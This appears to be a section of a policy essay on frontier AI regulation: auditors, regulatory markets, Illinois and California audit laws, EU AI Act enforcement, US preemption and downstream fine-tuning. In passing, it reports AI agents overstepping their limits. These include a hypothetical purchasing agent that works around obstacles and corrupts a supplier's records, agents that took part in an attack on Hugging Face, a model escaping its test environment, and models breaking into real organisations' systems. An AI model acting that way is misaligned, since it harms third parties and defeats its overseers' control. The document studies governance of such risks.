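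The drawbacks of tripartism are probably greater for frontier AI than for, say, factory safety. A developer's secrets include details that would help someone steal a model or get round its safeguards, and every additional organisation that holds them is another target for hackers. A zealous group could also undermine the cooperation that the regulator is trying to build. If the group sues over a late report that the regulator would have forgiven, the developer has less reason to be open with officials.

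It is also unclear which group should have the seat. In the case of the hospital's purchasing agent, the supplier did not know it had a stake in the safety of AI agents until its stock records were corrupted. A group that campaigns on privacy or copyright might not have represented its interests.

### Is this only several two-party relationships?

A defender of the two-party model might reply that none of this is new, because a regulator that oversees a developer and licenses an auditor has two relationships, and one can study each separately.

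When a state regulates two parties, it sometimes just has a separate two-party relationship with each. Suppose it requires a start-up to publish safety tests for the AI purchasing agent it built, and requires the hospital using the agent to train its staff. Each can comply whatever the other does, so modelling this as a three-party relationship adds nothing.

An arrangement with a third party is more than several two-party ones added together if changing only the third party's behaviour would change whether the company complies, with the company's legal duty and the regulator's behaviour held fixed. This test is not very useful unless the third party has interests of its own. A state inspector, for example, also affects whether a company complies, but the two-party model already counts the inspector as part of the regulator.

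The arrangement also cannot be reduced to two parties when regulated companies police each other by contract. If the start-up's contract lets it disconnect any hospital that removes the agent's spending limit, the hospital has a reason independent of the state to keep that limit. Hadfield's register would work similarly, since developers would register partly to keep their customers.

The test concerns compliance, not harm. Two companies can each obey the rules and still cause an accident together because of how their products interact. Such an accident is a reason to write better rules, but it does not show that either company's compliance depended on the other.

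An arrangement with a paid auditor cannot be reduced to a two-party model. Under the deterrence condition, a developer complies only if compliance costs less than the expected fine. Suppose compliance costs $20 million and the fine is $100 million. If the regulator detects 10% of violations on its own, the expected fine is $10 million, and the developer breaks the rule. If a diligent auditor raises the chance of detection to 50%, the expected fine is $50 million, and the developer complies. If the auditor is lax, the chance stays at 10%, and the developer still breaks the rule. Compliance therefore depends on the auditor's diligence, even when the developer's duty and the regulator's own efforts stay the same.

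The auditor also has to decide whether to audit thoroughly and report violations. Suppose that thorough work costs it an extra $1 million, and that reporting a violation loses it a client worth $4 million in future profits. Going easy on the client is then worth $5 million. If the regulator rechecks audits and catches a lax one 20% of the time, losing its licence would have to cost the auditor more than $25 million to keep it honest. The auditor would therefore need at least seven such clients, worth $28 million in total.

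The developer's power to dismiss the auditor affects the auditor's diligence, which in turn affects whether the developer complies. A regulator that looked at the two relationships separately could fail to understand why both were failing, even if it wrote a sensible rule for each.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested how auditors' incentives affect their reports in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit although the true emissions were typically higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their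 plants then polluted less, even though the legal limits had not changed.

The experiment is good evidence that auditors' behaviour can change the behaviour of the companies they audit. It is weaker evidence that the same remedy would work for AI. Someone can measure a chimney's emissions again the next day and compare the numbers, whereas two competent testers may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

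### Two proposals for licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a regulatory market, in which the government decides what regulation should achieve and private regulators compete over how to achieve it. These intermediaries would do much more than audit. Hadfield and Clark propose this because governments struggle to turn public demands such as "make AI safe" into technical requirements, especially quickly. If governments leave the job to industry, companies make choices about values that voters never approved.

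Their main example for frontier AI is red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Suppose a government wants to stop people from using frontier models to make biological weapons. It first announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts then decides which companies to license. Early on, the experts might apply only the general principle that a company's testing should justify high confidence that a skilled attacker could not get a model to help terrorists make certain toxins. They would keep evaluating the licensed companies and add more specific requirements or numerical targets as they learned.

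A developer could choose among the licensed companies and switch between them. Hadfield and Clark expect the companies to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because a company that failed to achieve the outcomes the government set would lose its licence.

A market of private regulators works only if the government can tell whether each regulator is achieving the required outcome. With self-driving cars, officials can count accidents. But if there have been no attacks with AI-designed toxins, officials can't tell whether that reflects good testing or luck. For the rare disasters that worry people most about frontier AI, the government would have to assess the quality of the testing, which requires the kind of technical judgement that the market was supposed to supply.

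*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) takes much of its inspiration from Hadfield and Clark but makes participation voluntary. Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the argument for regulating large developers as companies, proposes that a government commission license private bodies, which would publish safety and security standards. A developer could ask one of these bodies to certify it and would then face an annual audit. In return, the law would protect the developer from tort claims (lawsuits by people who suffer harm) when someone else's misuse of its models caused the harm.

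| | Regulatory markets | Private governance |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| Who licenses the private regulators? | The government of each jurisdiction | A commission with members from government agencies and appointed members |
| Who sets the goals? | The government | Mostly the private bodies, though legislators could set targets later |
| Who pays? | The developer, under a contract | Presumably the developer, since the bodies compete on cost |
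| What does the developer gain? | Permission to operate, and a choice of regulator | Protection from tort claims over misuse by others |
| What happens to a lax private regulator? | The government can suspend its licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it | The commission can revoke its licence, and all its clients lose their protection |

Ball, like Wang and colleagues, compares AI with the telephone, but he gives a different reason for not holding the telephone company liable. Telephones have so many uses that the company would have to pay for a large share of the country's crime, and Ball thinks this applies even more strongly to AI. He also worries that judges and juries without technical expertise would set the first standards for AI, in whatever order cases reached them.

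Victims would bear some of the cost. If someone used a certified developer's model to empty a pensioner's bank account and then disappeared, the pensioner could not recover the money from the developer, even if the developer had been careless. Ball would withdraw the protection if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. He also mentions weaker versions. One would protect developers only for incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Another would create a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. Hadfield and Freedman write in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that a recent Ohio bill uses such a presumption.

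Ball's protection would not have helped OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. He keeps developers fully liable for their own use of their models, such as when a model escapes from the developer's systems and harms other people. The case of the hospital's purchasing agent is less clear. The hospital did nothing most people would call misuse, so a court might decide the protection did not apply.

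Frontier AI may be a poor first application for both proposals. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But there are perhaps ten frontier developers, so overseeing, say, three private regulators would save the government little effort. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers of a particular kind of AI would be too few to sustain a competitive market.

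The invented figures for the auditor suggest that even ten clients might be too few. When the regulator caught 20% of lax audits, an auditor needed seven clients to have enough to lose. Only one auditor could have that many, which would leave little competition. If the regulator caught half of all lax audits, an auditor would need only $10 million at stake, so three clients would be enough and the market would have room for three auditors. Competition among private regulators may therefore depend on a government that is good at checking them, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that such a government would still need its own technical experts.

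### What Illinois and California have adopted

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act uses the same thresholds for large frontier developers as California and New York. Neither of those states requires an audit, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out.

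The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the governor's signature, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

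The auditor is entitled to see all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls, disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

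The state may see no more of the report than the public does. The developer sends the state the redacted copy. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still remove trade secrets and other sensitive details. An auditor could read something important that the developer then hides from officials.

The audit also covers compliance with only one section of the Act, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, to report on new models and to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. It does not cover the duty to report critical incidents, which is in another section. And because developers write their own frameworks, including the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, an auditor could find a developer fully compliant with a weak framework.

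The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Audits raise the chance of detection, but fines of that size would deter little. Publicity and lawsuits may deter more. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns developers that audit reports could guide regulators and be used as evidence in litigation. This risk gives developers a reason to fix problems before an audit, but also to be careful about what they write down.

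Illinois, like California and New York, places its main duty on the developer. But developers' compliance in Illinois will depend partly on how well private auditors do their work, so the two-party model describes how the law is enforced there less accurately than it describes whom the law binds.

California will approve auditors but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois does require audits, though its audit clause does not require the state to approve the auditors. California's governor signed SB 813 (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the bill's history) and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026.

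SB 813 requires a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, according to an article on its sponsor's website (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The audits in Illinois begin the same day. The verification organisations will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. An earlier version of SB 813 covered both audits of compliance with state law and assessments against more advanced safety standards, according to a California Assembly analysis.

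AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. According to a CalMatters summary, the bill also bars auditors from retaliating against whistleblowing employees and would let the state remove an auditor that broke the rules and refer the matter to the attorney general.

If developers in Illinois hired organisations with a Californian certificate, the two states would together have most of the parts of a regulatory market. The largest missing part would be a safety outcome set by a government. Developers outside Illinois would have less reason to take part. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes SB 813 as voluntary and does not list protection from lawsuits among its features. Hadfield and Freedman argue that developers can still benefit from verification, because it strengthens their position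 in court and because insurers could offer them lower premiums. Andrew Freedman has an interest in the idea, since he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verification. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal. The California Senate's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission*, an analysis of a January 2026 version of SB 813, names Fathom as the bill's source.

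Public-interest groups get much less from these laws than tripartism would give them. In Illinois, members of the public can report critical safety incidents and read redacted audits, but they cannot get the full reports through the state's public-records law. California will invite interested parties into working groups on safety standards. Neither arrangement lets a group see what the regulator sees or join the regulator's negotiations with a developer.

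### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois will let developers comply with federal rules instead of its own if the federal rules require equivalent audits, but a voluntary accord presumably does not qualify.

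Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator might notice problems that an annual auditor would miss, such as a weakness in a test environment the week before a model escapes from it.

This resembles the standing access that Wills wants for government supervisors, but a supervisor would have access by law, while a company can withdraw its invitation to an embedded evaluator. In the RIT model's terms, both promises supply an intermediary and a target, but hardly a regulator.

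### Will auditors go easy on the clients who choose them?

Hadfield and Clark discuss two failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to securities that turned out to be very risky, and the companies that issued the securities paid for the ratings. Hadfield and Clark blame the lack of government oversight and the law that shielded the agencies from liability for their mistakes. The second failure is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after American regulators had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems. That case is better evidence about underfunded oversight than about auditors, because Boeing's certification was not independent.

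The evidence from the ratings agencies and the Gujarat plants makes the objection hard to dismiss, and the Illinois safeguards answer only part of it. The ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from paying for a favourable report, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again next year. In the invented example, the auditor's $4 million in future profits came entirely from repeat business, so that money would be at stake even if the fee for the current audit were fixed. Publishing the report with the lead auditor's signature helps more, since a public mistake could cost the auditor other clients. But readers will see a redacted version, and they may not learn of a mistake until something goes wrong.

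Ball would make developers care whether their certifier is lax. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence after one client's model causes a disaster, all its other clients lose their protection too, so a careful developer has a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But the commission may hesitate to punish developers who did nothing wrong, especially if there are only two or three certifiers and half the industry would lose its protection at once. Ball calls the sanction a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct, so lesser failings might go unpunished. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government could first attach conditions to a licence or suspend it, which makes the threat of punishment more believable for the same reason that an enforcement pyramid needs intermediate sanctions.

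The Gujarat experiment suggests a more direct remedy, which is to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Illinois could have a state agency assign auditors, perhaps from California's list, while developers kept paying for the audits. Assigning auditors to about ten developers would take little work. Finding enough competent auditors with no ties to the companies would be harder, since much of the expertise is already inside the companies.

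An auditor can also depend on a developer for things other than money. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face using about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack, according to the article on Sen. McNerney's website. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an investigator that needs the developer's models to read through the evidence will find it hard to work without the developer's goodwill, even if the state chooses the investigator and pays its fee.

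## Several centres of authority and several levels of government

A frontier developer may have to deal with several governments as well as its auditors. If it sells a model in Chicago and Paris, it may face rules from Illinois, the United States, France and the EU. The word "multi-level" can refer to two features of this situation. Multi-level governance in the strict sense divides authority among levels of government. Polycentric governance spreads authority over several partly independent centres, public or private, none of which controls the whole.

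### Levels of government and centres of authority

The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks distinguished two types of multi-level governance in *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (2003). Type I consists of general-purpose jurisdictions at a few levels, each nested inside the next. Someone in Chicago lives in a city, a county, a state and a country, all of which govern many subjects. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises Type II jurisdictions as task-specific, overlapping and flexible. A water district and a school district, for instance, may cover different parts of the same three towns. The EU's arrangements for AI combine the two types, since France and the EU are general-purpose jurisdictions but the EU's AI Office deals only with AI.

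The idea of polycentric governance comes from research on American cities. Reformers in the 1950s thought that a metropolitan area with dozens of local governments was bound to be chaotic. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren replied in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961) that many independent centres could work as a system if they took account of one another, for example by competing, making contracts or having a way to settle disputes. Elinor Ostrom later compared police departments and found that small ones often patrolled neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but that crime laboratories benefited from scale. Testing a frontier model is probably more like running a crime laboratory than patrolling a neighbourhood, because it needs scarce experts and expensive equipment.

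Julia Black, a British legal scholar, argued in *Decentring Regulation* (2001) that the state has no monopoly on regulation, because knowledge and power are spread among governments, companies and other bodies that depend on one another. On this view, a cloud company that enforces its terms of service is regulating its customers, whether or not a government asked it to.

Several centres of authority can exist without several levels of government, and vice versa. A country may give its regions real powers over AI, but if the national government can overrule them and private bodies have no authority, it has two levels and only one centre. A city-state with a single level of government could still have polycentric governance if its courts, an independent regulator, insurers and private certifiers could each restrict what a developer does.

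### Who enforces the EU's AI Act

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, changed how the EU divides enforcement (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The AI Office's new powers have applied since 2 August (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, 2026).

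The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with the law, oversee most of the systems that companies build on those models. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, however, the AI Office alone supervises a system if one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model. It also supervises AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

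National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company developed every part of them. These include AI related to products with their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

If the hospital with the purchasing agent were in France, supervision would work like this:

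| Company | What it did | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model | AI Office |
| Start-up | Built the agent on the developer's model | French authority |
| Hospital | Used the agent | French authority |
| Developer, if it had built the agent itself | Trained the model and built the agent | AI Office for both |

If the developer bought the start-up, the AI Office would take over supervision of the agent, although nothing about the agent had changed. The hospital would still answer to the French authority. (Neither authority would have many duties to enforce over the agent itself, because a purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act.)

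The French authority might blame the model's tendency to look for ways around obstacles, while the AI Office might blame the start-up for giving the agent too many tools. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that harm from an agent can result from the interaction of a model, outside tools and the setting in which the agent is used, and that different companies can hold the relevant information. Each authority could then honestly conclude that the other should deal with the problem.

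Authorities might also disagree about which of them is in charge. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the exceptions as "untested" and notes that many member states have several market surveillance authorities. If a developer sold hospitals a tool for scheduling scans, someone would have to decide whether it was related to a medical device.

Finally, a national authority and the AI Office might disagree about whether to act. If the authority has good reason to suspect a company under the Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to look into the matter. The Office then has four months to say whether it intends to act and, if not, why not, which is a long time given that the developer can change the system overnight.

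The AI Office can take a system off a country's market without the national authority's consent, though it must notify the authority first. It needs the country's help if a company obstructs an inspection, because it has no police of its own. Where national law requires a judge to authorise the inspection, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

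### Washington and the states

No federal statute settles how authority over AI is divided in the United States. At the beginning of December 2026, a frontier developer is regulated by California under its frontier law, and from January 2027 it will also be regulated by New York and Illinois. Federal agencies can apply general laws, such as the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The start-up and the hospital are regulated by whichever states have rules for them.

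The Trump administration has tried to limit states' role in regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the executive order of December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Such preemption normally requires an Act of Congress or a regulation made under one. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law on their own authority.

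Federal opposition may still have influenced the states. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, the White House wrote to a state senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on frontier developers. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter may not have been decisive.

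Minnesota bans technology that creates realistic fake nude images of people. xAI sued to stop the ban, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, 2026, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed, but its case rests on freedom of speech, so even a final ruling might not settle whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI.

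The Justice Department has since merged its task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over the old one's open cases and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body's stated priorities are countering AI misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, so it is unclear how much effort it will put into challenging state laws.

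Congress could settle the matter but has not agreed on how. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The following month Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would preserve state rules for deployers and users. If it passed in that form, the hospital would still answer to its state, but the developer in the hospital case would answer mainly to the federal government on those three subjects,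 and the start-up might too if it counted as a developer.

In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, which is enough to pass a bill in the House but too few to end a Senate filibuster or override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

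Under a federal floor, a developer would answer to both levels of government, and the two governments could disagree about which law was more protective. Suppose federal law required developers to report critical incidents within a week. New York's 72-hour deadline would presumably survive, and California's 15-day deadline would not. But if California required reports on many more kinds of incident than federal law did, someone would have to decide whether its slower but broader law was more protective.

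The case for a single national rule is that conflicting state laws are expensive or even impossible to follow. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group: online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue its economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

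The example illustrates the problem well, but frontier developers face a much milder version of it. California, New York and Illinois define large developers in the same way, and the duties they impose mostly add to one another. A developer that meets New York's reporting deadline satisfies both deadlines.

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, replies that states can experiment while Congress does nothing, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This resembles the principle of subsidiarity, which assigns authority to the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. A model capable of a nationwide cyberattack seems to call for national rules, but a federal government that has passed none is not doing so. That is the best argument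 for state laws on frontier developers, including Fiefia's own bill, and it would be much weaker if Congress passed a strong law.

### What a polycentric account predicts

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, call for a "federalized, polycentric" system of AI governance, with checks and balances among four kinds of actor: people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. They count those AI systems as actors because of their effects, such as deciding on loans, and do not claim they are persons. This fourth category is of little help to a regulator deciding who must follow its rules, because the regulator can't fine a model, and a person or company would have to make any changes to it.

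More usefully here, they argue that existing data protection, product safety and competition law each deal with part of AI, without a shared account of who is responsible for what. If they are right, AI would have many centres of authority but hardly a polycentric system in the sense Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren meant, because the centres take too little account of one another.

"Polycentric" is worth adopting as a description only if it predicts something the two-party model misses. One prediction is that companies will enlist one authority against another, as xAI did when the Justice Department supported it against Minnesota. The two-party model cannot predict this because it has only one regulator.

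A polycentric account also predicts that a weak regulator may get more compliance than its own penalties can explain. If a developer risks fines from two authorities for the same conduct, it has a reason to comply when the cost of compliance, C, is less than the sum of the two expected fines, p₁F₁ + p₂F₂. In the earlier examples, the expected fine was $100,000 in California and €60 million in the EU. If keeping to a safety framework costs $10 million, an analysis of California alone predicts that the developer will break its promises. But if EU law requires much the same framework, the developer will probably keep its promises in both places. Researchers could test this by comparing developers that sell in the EU with those that do not.

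EU rules can affect people whose own governments did not make them, and Anthropic's watermarks are some early evidence of this. According to Slaughter and May, the company now marks AI-generated text for users worldwide and has linked this to the AI Act. The law firm adds that the reason for marking text worldwide may be practical, because running a separate model for each region takes a lot of computing power.

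### Who holds the regulators to account?

The main objection to polycentric governance is that when many bodies share authority, each can blame the others. In Colorado, for example, the governor could say that lawsuits forced the state to weaken its AI law, while the Justice Department could say that the state chose to do so before any court had ruled. A voter who preferred the old law would not know whom to hold responsible.

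In *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008), Black treats a regulator's legitimacy as its acceptance both by those it governs and by those on whose behalf it governs. These groups may want incompatible things. For instance, developers will accept an auditor more readily if it protects their secrets, whereas the public may trust it only if it publishes its findings. Black aims to explain how regulators respond to such demands and offers no general solution.

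Her analysis weakens the objection by showing that a regulator can be accountable without a single superior. It can owe explanations to courts, legislatures and other regulators at the same time. But acceptance is a low standard, since companies may accept a regulator because it is lenient.

Mark Bovens's standard is more demanding. As Rost explains, he divides accountability into transparency, answerability and the possibility of sanctions. The AI Office does well on all three when it fines a company, because it must publish its decision and give the company its preliminary findings beforehand, and the EU's Court of Justice may cancel the fine. When the Office declines a national authority's request to act, it must give its reasons, but the amended Act neither requires it to publish them nor lets the national authority overrule it. The Office is therefore more accountable for doing too much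 than for doing too little. This is worrying because, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, the Office is probably understaffed, and an understaffed regulator will probably do too little.

### Who can order a stop?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make a related objection about frontier AI in *Who Can Say No?*. They argue that the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it belong to different actors, and that no structure connects them. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, outside evaluators can only warn, and governments can act only within their borders.

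This is partly wrong about the EU, where the AI Office can order a company to withdraw or restrict a model. The point about borders is stronger. An EU order would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. California's proposed emergency shutdown power might cover such a case.

A system with many authorities can still stop a model's release. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how every station must approve a rocket launch, and a single refusal halts the countdown. Several regulators could each have the same power over the release of a model. The drawback is that safe models would be blocked more often. If three regulators each wrongly blocked 5% of safe models, and their errors were independent, about 14% of safe models would be blocked.

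Defenders of polycentric governance reply that when authorities overlap, one can catch what another misses. Suppose three authorities each have a 40% chance of noticing that a developer has hidden a dangerous test result. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice 78% of the time. But if all three rely on the same report from the developer, and the report omits the result, three authorities are no better than one. The authorities may also try less hard because each expects the others to look. If each one's chance falls to 15%, at least one will notice only 39% of the time, which is slightly worse than a single authority with a 40% chance.

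Rost finds a similar weakness in the hypothetical case of a superintelligent AI with authority over people. Safeguards that normally work independently would start to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. Regulators of frontier developers may have a milder form of this problem if they all rely on the same few experts.

There is some evidence that one organisation's discovery can help another. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. But the break-ins had already happened, and no authority had required Anthropic to search.

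Overlapping authorities are more likely to catch failures if they have separate sources of information and can share what they learn. California can issue subpoenas, auditors in Illinois will read internal documents, and the AI Office can question a company's staff in the EU. Sharing is harder because the amended AI Act allows the Office to use the information it collects with its new powers only for the purposes of that Act. An EU inspector who found evidence of a danger to people in California might therefore not be allowed to warn the state.

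## Downstream developers who modify a model

The case for binding only frontier developers rests on the assumption that they control what happens to their models after release. Downstream developers are a good test of that assumption because they change a model, or the software around it, after the original developer has finished testing.

A modification can make a model more dangerous by improving its abilities or by weakening its safeguards, and either can happen by accident. If a security company makes a model better at finding weaknesses in the company's own software, the model also gets better at finding them in other software. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened models' safety training, including that of models available only through an API. A bank that fine-tuned a model on customer-service transcripts might make it less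 safe without noticing.

Improvements can also be cheap. Williams and colleagues draw on work by Davidson and others, who compared techniques for improving a trained model by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on a test. If teaching a model to use a web browser raises its score as much as five times the training compute would have, the "compute-equivalent gain" is five. Most of the techniques they studied achieved more than five, and many more than 20, although fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. This work is also from 2023, and frontier developers now use many such techniques before release, so later modifiers may have less to gain.

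Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modification caused harm. It is hard to prove that a particular change was responsible, and journalists who report misuse seldom ask whether somebody had modified the model. Modified image generators have helped people make more realistic fake pictures, so some harm is likely, but nobody knows how common it is.

### What each company does not know

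A downstream developer often knows too little about the original model to judge the risks of changing it, and the original developer can't foresee every change. In principle, the original developer could work out before release how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change the model's behaviour, and leave a margin of safety. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon. This is difficult because the change depends on data that the original developer has not seen.

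After something goes wrong, the two companies may blame each other. Wang and colleagues thought nobody could cleanly separate the original model's contribution from the modifier's. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, are more optimistic, because investigators can give both versions the same input if the developer keeps a copy of the original. If a fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime and the original does not, the fault probably lies in the modification.

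Comparing the modified model with the original would mislead investigators in the case of the hospital's purchasing agent. The original had no tools, so it could not have corrupted the supplier's stock records, and investigators would put all the blame on the start-up. Yet the model's tendency to look for ways around obstacles may have come from its original training. The comparison works better when the modification added the fault than when it enabled an existing fault to cause damage.

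The original developer can also cause problems for downstream systems by improving its own product. Schnurr (2026) imagines a hospital where one company's system scores patients' risk before surgery and another company's system uses the scores to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward (*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). The first company makes its system more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms then become less reliable, even though the alarm system has not changed, because its maker tested it with the old scores.

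### Three ways to regulate modifications

Williams and colleagues compare three options, which a government could combine.

A government could impose duties on downstream developers directly. A regulator could then act against a company that removed a safeguard, without going through the original developer. The duties might be light, such as registering or adding the changes to the original documentation. They might also include producing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

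The main drawback of regulating downstream developers is the number of companies involved. Small companies would find compliance hardest, and some would leave the market or ignore the law. Regulators could also investigate only a small share of the companies. An office that can carry out 100 investigations a year could investigate each of ten frontier developers several times. But if it had to cover the 18,000 Azure OpenAI customers of late 2023 and chose among them at random, each would face a 0.6% chance of investigation that year. Even a fine of €15 million would then have an expected cost of only about €83,000. The office could do better by concentrating on risky modifications, if it could identify them.

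Alternatively, a government could require upstream developers to limit what others do with their models. Developers might have to test modified versions before release, vet customers, cap the amount of fine-tuning or cut off anyone who trains a model on forbidden data. Several already do some of this. This option resembles the two-party model because the regulator would deal with only a few companies, but its success also depends on the customers who modify the models. Their conduct would depend partly on how carefully the developer monitored them, so the developer would be an intermediary as well as a target of regulation.

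If the developer faces a fine for its customers' harmful modifications but earns little from their useful ones, it would probably be cautious and forbid many of both. It might also store customers' data for long periods to prove that it had monitored them. If its checks failed, the regulator would have no power over the customer. Williams and colleagues also point out that a developer barred from fine-tuning on certain data could evade the rule by setting up a subsidiary to do it. They suggest holding whoever has economic control responsible, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan would treat related companies as one.

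A government could also rely on tort law and voluntary guidance instead of adding new duties. Tort law already requires people to take reasonable care, and it can cover risks that legislators did not foresee. However, the supplier in the hospital case would have to prove that the start-up or the developer was careless and that this caused the damage, even though most of the evidence is on their computers. Guidance is quick to publish and lets a government try out a rule before making it compulsory. It may also influence what courts regard as reasonable care. But most of the thousands of downstream developers could ignore guidance, and those who intend harm would do so.

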